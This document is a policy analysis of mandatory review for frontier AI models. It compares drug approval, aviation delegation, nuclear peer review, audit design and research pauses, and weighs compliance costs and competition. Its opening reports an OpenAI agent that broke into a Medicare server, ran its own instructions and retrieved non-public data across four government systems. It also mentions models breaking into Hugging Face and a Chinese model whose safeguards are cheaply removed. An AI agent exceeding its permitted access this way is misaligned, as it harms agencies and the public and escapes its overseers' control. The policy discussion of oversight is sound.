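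OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics service run by the agency Services Australia, found a way to run its own instructions on the server, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

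| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
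| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the breach, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September but did not mention the breach, according to the minister.

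The best evidence here for self-reporting is that OpenAI did report the breach, which the Australian government had apparently not noticed and might never have discovered. But the company didn't send an email until 29 days after it recorded the incident, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. Under a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days earlier. California's law might not have helped even if it had applied, because a break-in like this would probably fall outside its narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

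A reporting deadline would not have shortened the longer delay, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the breach while searching old records after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, it might have found the breach much later.

An outside auditor would not easily have found it either. OpenAI's search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and an auditor who picked a million runs at random out of a billion would have had a 0.1 percent chance of including this one. An auditor could more usefully check whether the developer searches all its records automatically, how soon it does so, and whether the search catches test cases the auditor has planted. Voluntary agreements could include such checks, but those with CAISI mainly cover model testing.

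The Australian side was slow too. No one read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. A law that requires developers to report incidents also needs an office with enough staff to read the reports, judge which are urgent and warn the people affected.

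## What does the record of other industries show?

Voluntary AI testing is about three years old, and mandatory review of frontier models has almost no history. Other industries have used approval before sale, delegated checks, peer review, private audits and research pauses for much longer. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these arrangements, and investigators have examined a few failures in detail.

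### Medicines: does prior approval delay useful products?

Since 1938, US drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the original law, a company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, initially 60 days. OpenAI's proposed rule for late AI evaluations works in much the same way.

Congress tightened US drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the US market under the old law because she thought the testing was inadequate. But companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for experiments, with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and ten deformed babies were born to women who took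 it early in pregnancy. The approval rule didn't cover these experiments, and a rule that covers only the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA control over tests on people and ended automatic approval. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the downsides of these changes. The number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a formula nobody had sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

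To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model from 1948–62 data, based on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. Consumers saved at most $100 million to $150 million by buying fewer ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

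One of Peltzman's comparisons is less favorable to his argument. He used evaluations by the American Medical Association to list drugs that might not work, making the list as long as possible. It included 8 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62, but only 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. The amendments may therefore have screened out some ineffective drugs. Peltzman argued that patients had spent too little on such drugs for this to change the result. He left safety to a separate study.

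The main criticism is that other things also changed around 1962. Companies may already have made the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide would probably have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a comparison because it faced the same scientific problems but didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

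From this difference, they estimated that US regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug (a range of 1.8 to 2.3 times), which was a little over a third of the total increase in costs. The comparison is imperfect because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, but both problems would tend to make the estimate too low. Their estimate is more convincing than Peltzman's because they didn't attribute everything that happened after 1962 to the law.

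Most of this evidence concerns the burden of proving effectiveness and of tighter control over trials. Before the law Peltzman studied, the United States had required safety approval for 24 years, and companies were still introducing about 40 new drugs a year. Most proposals for AI review concern safety, so his results probably overstate the burden these proposals would impose. A test that also made reviewers weigh a model's benefits, as the FRONTIER Act would, is closer to that law.

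### Can money shorten the wait?

The FDA took about seven months to approve a drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, according to rough data that Grabowski and colleagues collected. A shortage of staff was only part of the reason. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman's sources at the agency blamed one official who distrusted the companies and could block approvals. Senior managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970. Congress also gave officials a reason to be slow. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but none on its failure to approve a drug. An AI reviewer would probably face the same pressure, because harmful models usually get more news coverage than delayed ones.

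In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review their drugs faster. Review times fell significantly. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

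Faster review may still have let more problems through. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compares drugs approved before and after the fees began. Of every 100 drugs approved before the fees, 21.2 later received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 26.7 of every 100 approved after. A simple comparison can't show that speed caused the difference, because newer drugs may differ in other ways. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, therefore also considered how novel each drug was and how much later it reached the United States than other countries.

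More recent evidence also supports faster approval in at least some cases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That was an emergency, though, so delay was unusually harmful.

The fees suggest that a legislature can use funding to speed up reviews without abolishing them. An AI testing agency that charged developers could hire more staff when it had more models to review, although it would then depend on the industry for money. The comparison is weaker on timing. If a developer released a new model every four months, it would release nearly seven during a 27-month review, and even a seven-month review, as in 1962, would end after the next model was out.

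Drug reviewers also have a settled method, the controlled trial, which compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. A drug agency can get through the results faster by hiring more reviewers. No test is as reliable at showing whether an AI model might escape human control, so an AI agency would have to spend some of its money on research that might not produce one. Mistakes may also be harder to undo with AI, because nobody can withdraw every copy of a model whose weights are public, whereas a company can stop shipping a dangerous pill.

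### Aviation: what happens when a company does the regulator's checks?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft before airlines can use them, but it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The FAA then needs fewer specialists, and these employees know the aircraft better than outside officials do, but they still work for the company that wants the certificate.

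Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system and entered service in 2017. Its new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing another 157.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. In its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five themes in the report:

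- pressure to cut costs and compete with Airbus's new A320neo
- faulty assumptions about the design and its performance
- a culture of concealment at Boeing
- conflicts of interest among employees who represented the FAA
- Boeing's influence over the way the FAA supervised it

The last of these may be the most useful for anyone designing an AI reviewer. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Hiring more experts would not have solved that problem. The experts needed some protection from their managers, such as a rule that anyone who overrules a safety finding must give written reasons to an outside body.

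The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is not a neutral academic study, and it examined a case that had gone badly wrong. American aviation used delegation for decades while flying became very safe. One disaster can show how delegated checks fail, but not how often. Several of the conditions in Boeing's case also exist in AI. The company was racing a competitor, knew far more about its product than the regulator did, and was too important to the economy for officials to treat it like any other company. A regulator of about five frontier developers would be in a similar position.

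The private reviewers in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would work for separate companies with other clients. The September 2026 accord is closer to Boeing's arrangement, because its auditors report to the developers' boards.

Aviation differs from AI mainly because it has established standards. Engineers broadly agree on what can make an aircraft crash, how to calculate the chance of a part failing, and how low that chance has to be. A regulator that delegates approvals to a company's employees can supervise them more easily when it can compare their decisions with a published standard. Much of frontier AI has no such standard, so an employee can approve a model based on a judgment that no outsider can clearly call wrong.

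A flaw in an AI model can also endanger more people at once than a flaw in an aircraft. Airlines kept flying the MAX after the first crash, but each aircraft could endanger only its own passengers and people nearby. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it can exploit the model wherever people use it. A developer can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but regulators can't do the same with an open model. Anthropic's proposal for AI testing modeled on aviation would therefore work much better for closed models than for open ones.

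### Nuclear power: can an industry police itself?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies responded by creating and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends people who have run reactors to inspect other companies' plants. The companies helped write INPO's performance objectives and committed to meeting them. They also oversee INPO but gave it enough authority to press individual members to change, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

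Plants have performed much better since then. INPO's head, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, said that a typical reactor's output had risen from about 63 percent of its maximum in the 1980s to around 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none.

These figures come from someone with an interest in showing that INPO works, and there is no comparison group of plants without it. The government also strengthened its rules after Three Mile Island, while operators gained experience and had commercial reasons to keep their plants running. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because a former operator can spot bad habits that a written rule doesn't cover. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much credit it deserves.

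INPO also had two unusual sources of power over its members. The first was their shared fear that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The second was insurance. Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, reactor owners share the bill if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers. Membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant that stayed out would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

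The third source of power was the regulator. The NRC licenses reactors and can order one to shut down, so a company that ignored INPO still had to deal with the government. The two also work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

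The frontier AI industry shares INPO's first source of power, since it has few companies and one developer's accident can bring new restrictions on all of them. It mostly lacks the other two. No insurer can keep a developer out of the market for refusing peer review, and US law gives no regulator clear power to shut down a model for failing a safety review.

A legislature could create pressure similar to that from insurance by making AI developers share responsibility for catastrophic losses. Suppose five developers were covered by such a law, and one caused $12 billion in damage but had only $2 billion in insurance. If the five split the remaining $10 billion equally, each would pay $2 billion. The four careful developers would therefore have a strong reason to inspect the fifth before anything went wrong. They might also use inspections to keep out new competitors, so someone independent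 would have to decide who could join the group.

Competition makes peer review harder in AI than in nuclear power. When INPO began, most electric utilities served their own regions and lost little by teaching each other how to run a plant. Frontier developers sell to the same customers, and they worry about what rivals could learn, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. Developers would therefore probably accept inspectors from a nonprofit more readily than a team from a rival.

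INPO's inspectors could also use what they learned at one reactor for years, because reactors change slowly. An AI inspector's experience with one model may be of limited use for the next. Anyone with enough hardware can also copy an open model and start running it the next day, outside an inspector's reach, which no nuclear company could do with another company's reactor.

### Auditing: does it matter who pays?

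The best experimental evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

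1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, high enough to cover a real audit.
3. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

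Under the old system, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

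A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. It could order a plant closed or cut off its electricity. More honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if plants had expected the regulator to ignore them.

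The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed or whether paying auditors from a central fund would be enough on its own. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe or skip the measurements if nobody checked the work. Random assignment and repeat measurements made both riskier. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

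Gujarat's old audit system had several safeguards that would sound reassuring in an AI bill. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what a proper audit would cost for most plants, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

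The FRONTIER Act also relies heavily on licensing reviewers and threatening to revoke their licences, while letting the developers they review hire them. Gujarat's experience suggests this could be too weak. ARI's plan for developers to pay reviewers through a common fund is closer to the system that worked, but in its later phases each developer would still choose one of its reviewers. Neither plan includes all four parts of the experiment.

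Repeat checks might be easier in AI. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second team can run the same tests on it. If a reviewer ran 200 tests, a regulator could choose 40 at random for another team to repeat, the same proportion as in Gujarat. Some answers would vary by chance, but the teams could measure that by running each test several times.

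However, repeating a test only shows whether the first reviewer ran it properly. In Gujarat, everyone knew which pollutants to measure and what the legal limits were. With AI, two reviewers could get the same score on a test that is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous. Paying reviewers for accuracy would also be hard, because a regulator would often have no reliable answer to compare with their judgment.

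The small number of developers is another problem. Random assignment made it hard for a plant and its auditor to count on working together again because there were hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. With five developers and perhaps four qualified reviewers, each developer would soon have worked with every reviewer. A reviewer that upset one large developer might also risk losing a good part of its other business, such as consulting work. A regulator could reduce that risk by limiting what else reviewers could sell.

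### Biology: do research pauses end?

Biologists have stopped potentially dangerous research several times. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous or easier to spread.

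| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the pause? | Leading scientists | The US government |
| What stopped? | Certain experiments, by voluntary agreement | New federal funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| How long did it last? | About seven months | 38 months |
| What ended it? | A conference agreed on precautions matched to each experiment's risk | The government adopted a framework for reviewing proposals |
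| What came next? | Federal safety guidelines in 1976, which officials later relaxed | Reviews of four projects |

The recombinant DNA pause ended at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of the scientists there agreed that work could resume with suitable precautions, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. They also agreed that some experiments were still too dangerous to carry out. Laboratories then had specific precautions to take before resuming, and these could be relaxed as evidence accumulated.

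The pause in funding for certain gain-of-function research, which began on 17 October 2014, followed an earlier pause that researchers agreed to themselves. In 2012 they stopped work on the bird flu virus H5N1 for about a year after two groups had made it spread through the air between ferrets, according to Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. A series of accidents at federal laboratories then led the government to reassess safety at its own laboratories, as NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) explains.

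The moratorium on research into dangerous viruses was only partial. It affected 21 projects that were already under way, but officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Some exceptions make sense, since research on a dangerous virus can also help people prepare for it. But these exemptions allowed nearly half of the affected projects to continue before the government had settled how to judge the risks.

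The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its new framework, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts who had taken part in the discussions thought the framework left important questions open, including how to publish risky results responsibly.

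Reviewers examined only four projects while the framework was active, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. Two of the four had already passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause, and their researchers had used the money for other work in the meantime. The small number alone doesn't show whether very few scientists proposed experiments dangerous enough to need a review or the definition was too narrow. Neither pause provides good evidence about safety, because nobody knows what accidents would have happened without it.

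Both pauses led to rules that outlasted them. The recombinant DNA case offers more hope for AI, since frontier developers are also few enough to meet in one room. But OpenAI decided for itself when to end its 2026 pauses, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had to persuade colleagues from many institutions. The scientists also had less money at stake than AI developers do.

The government's method in 2014 would be hard to use on AI companies. Many virologists depended on federal grants, so officials could stop projects by withholding money. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier training, so a government would need a legal ban or control over computing power. A 38-month pause would also be very long by AI standards. One that began in January 2027 would last until March 2030.

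In both biology and AI, one reason to stop early is that inspectors may have no practical way to reverse a mistake. A virus that escapes a laboratory can reproduce, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Biologists could partly protect themselves by working with organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no close equivalent, because even if they keep a model in a closed computing environment, a stolen copy would work just as well outside it.

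## What would each route do to innovation and competition?

Mandatory review could slow innovation by delaying users' access to new models, making developers spend money on compliance, making it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and pushing some work abroad. It could also help innovation if it gave developers clear rules, earned customers' trust, or prevented incidents that lead to abrupt restrictions. Nobody has measured these effects for frontier models, but a few calculations show which could be large. Funding for AI institutes raises the same questions and has drawbacks too.

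### The arithmetic of delay

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The table converts waits of different lengths into points at that rate.

| Length of wait | Points of the trend | For comparison |
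|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | About as long as OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | The longest early access period in Executive Order 14409 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | The longest early access period in a draft of that order |
| 182 days | 7.0 | The training pause that FLI asked for in 2023 |

The shorter waits would lower the score of the best available model by less than the uncertainty in one model's score, which is usually about 3 points either way. The longest wait, 182 days, would have a noticeable effect. If every model had waited that long, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155, would have reached users in June 2026, the month they actually got Fable 5, which scored 162.

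The effect of mandatory review depends on whether the law delays release or training. During a release delay, the developer can keep building the next model, and its staff can use the finished one. If every model waits 30 days, users get each one 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next.

Repeated pauses in training add up. If a developer needs 120 days to produce each model and a law adds a 30-day halt to training every time, each model takes 150 days, and the trend slows from 14 points a year to about 11. After two years, users are 5.6 points behind instead of 1.2. This assumes that researchers learn nothing useful during the halts, which is probably too pessimistic.

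A long release delay can also slow development, because developers use customers' money and feedback to build the next model. According to Epoch's dates, OpenAI released seven numbered versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and July 2026, and all but one of the gaps between them were shorter than 90 days. If each release had been delayed by 90 days, OpenAI would usually have had the next version ready before customers received the current one, so it would probably have released fewer versions with bigger changes.

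These figures are useful only for comparing delays. The slope depends on the starting date, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found about 15 points a year from April 2024. The units are also arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch updates the index. Seven points might matter very little to someone who uses a chatbot to write emails, but a great deal to a laboratory whose work the previous model could not quite do.

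Mandatory review slows a developer only if it adds to the time before release. If a developer would have spent three weeks testing a model anyway, an outside reviewer who works during those weeks doesn't delay the release.

Delay can still cost far more than the review. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, a 30-day wait would postpone about $164 million of sales, while a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. Users may lose even more than developers, since *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with users.

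### How much would compliance cost?

The most detailed cost estimate for large models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation, using San Francisco salaries and assuming each developer needed five extra staff for at least three months.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
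|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its choices make the percentages look small. It counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. Its figures for outside evaluation also look low compared with Brundage and colleagues' estimates for audits.

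The conclusion holds even if costs are much higher, though. A developer large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If the whole regime cost it $20 million a year, that would be at most about 0.6 percent of its AI spending.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, reached a similarly modest figure for New York's RAISE Act. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

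Rinehart treats the wide range as a sign that the costs are unpredictable. It may equally mean that language models estimate them poorly, since none of the answers came from a developer's actual records. The version of the law Rinehart used also required regular outside audits, which the final law does not require.

Some estimates are much higher, but they describe smaller projects. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. It also gives a maximum compliance cost of €400,000 for some types of system. That would be 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but 0.04 percent of a €1 billion one.

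*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which tripling compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. That 20-point drop means the startup was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. A frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue would have to be spending $500 million on compliance to be in the same position.

None of these estimates includes the cost of safeguards that a reviewer might demand, which could easily become the largest expense, as OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring cost suggests. Requiring safeguards by law adds no cost for developers that would have installed them anyway. Other developers would have to spend more, but that spending would also provide most of the extra safety.

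### Which companies would be exempt?

The US laws and bills exempt most of the AI industry. The table applies them to five imaginary companies.

| Company | Duties in California and New York | Duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A travel website that runs another company's model | None | None |
| A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations | None | None |
| A startup with a model above 10^26 operations and $30 million in revenue | Model reports and incident reports | Model reports and incident reports |
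| A developer with $800 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus a safety framework | The same, plus a safety framework and a yearly audit |
| A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over three years | The same as the company above | The same as the company above, plus an IVO |

New York's law expressly excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's lower threshold would cover the second company in the table if it sold its model there.

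The bill's effect on companies that modify someone else's model is less certain. The bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts both the original training run and any substantial modification a developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a startup spends $50,000 adapting an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. One could read the clause as making the startup a frontier developer. Its duties would be light because of its size, but it might still have to pay a lawyer to identify them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep such companies out of the market. Congress could avoid the problem by counting only the operations a company performs itself, but it would then need another rule for companies that make an existing model much more dangerous.

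### What happened at France's 50-employee threshold?

Rules that depend on size can also discourage companies from growing. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labor law, which becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then, among other requirements, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll and create a health and safety committee.

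An unusually large number of French companies stay just below 50 employees, and the share that innovate drops sharply there. This alone doesn't prove that the law is responsible, because companies of different sizes may differ in other ways. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. This growth normally led companies to innovate more, but the effect was much weaker for those just below the threshold.

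They then used an economic model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the rules were equivalent to a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7 percent. The loss was all in incremental patents, with no measurable effect on radical ones. Companies that expected to cross the threshold seemed to want an invention big enough to make crossing it worthwhile.

There is little reason to expect the 5.7 percent figure to apply to frontier AI, but if it did, the capabilities trend would slow from 14 points a year to about 13.2. A large developer is unlikely to turn down revenue to avoid a review that costs well under 1 percent of its spending. The French estimate comes from the behavior of a large population of companies, while the strictest part of the FRONTIER Act would cover about five, so the choices of one or two chief executives could make the effect much larger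 or smaller. Labor rules and safety reviews also impose quite different burdens.

The incentive to stay just below a threshold is the effect most likely to carry over, and the compute threshold is easier to stay below than the revenue threshold. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. It could also let the model use more computing power when answering questions, a shift that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described as already under way. Some of this effort would produce more efficient models, so the threshold might redirect innovation more than reduce it. But these workarounds would also leave capable models outside the review.

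Aghion and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the French rules are all bad, since the benefits could exceed the costs. Their study estimates only the costs, and an estimate of AI review's effect on innovation would have the same limitation.

### Does review protect the largest developers?

Compliance costs can concentrate a market, because a large company can spread them over more sales. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) repeats this concern about AI, and The Future Society's figures illustrate it. The larger model in its analysis needed 33 times the investment of the smaller one but less than twice the compliance spending, so compliance's share of the budget was 19 times as large for the smaller model.

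The usual reply is that rules can exempt small developers, as the American ones mostly do. This reply has some force, especially since compliance costs little compared with computing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs about as much power as a small city. The paper also projects that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that can raise $3 billion for chips can almost certainly pay an auditor $5 million. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the market's concentration mainly to such up-front investment. The market also became concentrated before any of these laws took effect.

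Having to wait for approval would hurt newcomers more than the fee would. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a review, but a startup launching its first model has nothing else to sell. If it spends $50 million a month, a 90-day review costs it $150 million before it earns anything. Tiered rules would help only if they exempted the startup from the wait as well as the paperwork. This objection is much stronger against Sexton's plan, which covers developers of any size, than against the FRONTIER Act, which involves no wait.

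Newcomers could also have trouble finding a reviewer. If only four firms qualify as IVOs and the five largest developers have already hired them, the sixth developer may have to wait or pay more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that competition among private regulators would partly relieve the problems of a government monopoly on regulation. But that requires enough reviewers to compete. Gujarat's pollution auditors also competed for clients under the old system, with poor results. A public reviewer that must accept every developer on the same terms might suit newcomers better.

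CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for mandatory audits, which raises the suspicion that the company wants to hold back competitors. It may also sincerely want the rules, or prefer one federal law to several state ones. Its motive is hard to establish and matters less than the text of the measure. A demand for lower revenue thresholds or a long approval process would be worrying, since either would hurt smaller rivals more than OpenAI. Industry support is also not universal. The Washington Examiner reported in June that industry groups opposed the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, as did civil society and labor groups.

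### Can a US review reach Chinese models?

American companies already have an alternative to American models. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that businesses from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which they found cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

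Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Both companies chose Chinese models when no US law required approval before release, so review can't be the main reason companies choose them. But review could make Chinese models more attractive if it delayed or restricted American ones.

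The size of that effect depends partly on how far behind the Chinese models are. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Mahmood put the gap at about seven months. Epoch's data for July suggest about five. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157, which the trend for the best models had reached in early February. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, the gap could be three to seven months.

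If only American models had to wait, a 30-day delay would use up about a fifth of a five-month lead, and a 182-day delay would use up all of it. The delay would affect their lead in the market, but American developers could still use their better models internally to build the next ones.

A release delay might also slow Chinese developers. According to the House chairs, federal investigations found that major Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. Companies can't copy a model this way before outsiders can use it. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, a 30-day delay in American releases would shrink the lead by less than 30 days, though how much less is unknown.

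The lead may already be gone in some areas. The chairs describe a September report in which an American developer said that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

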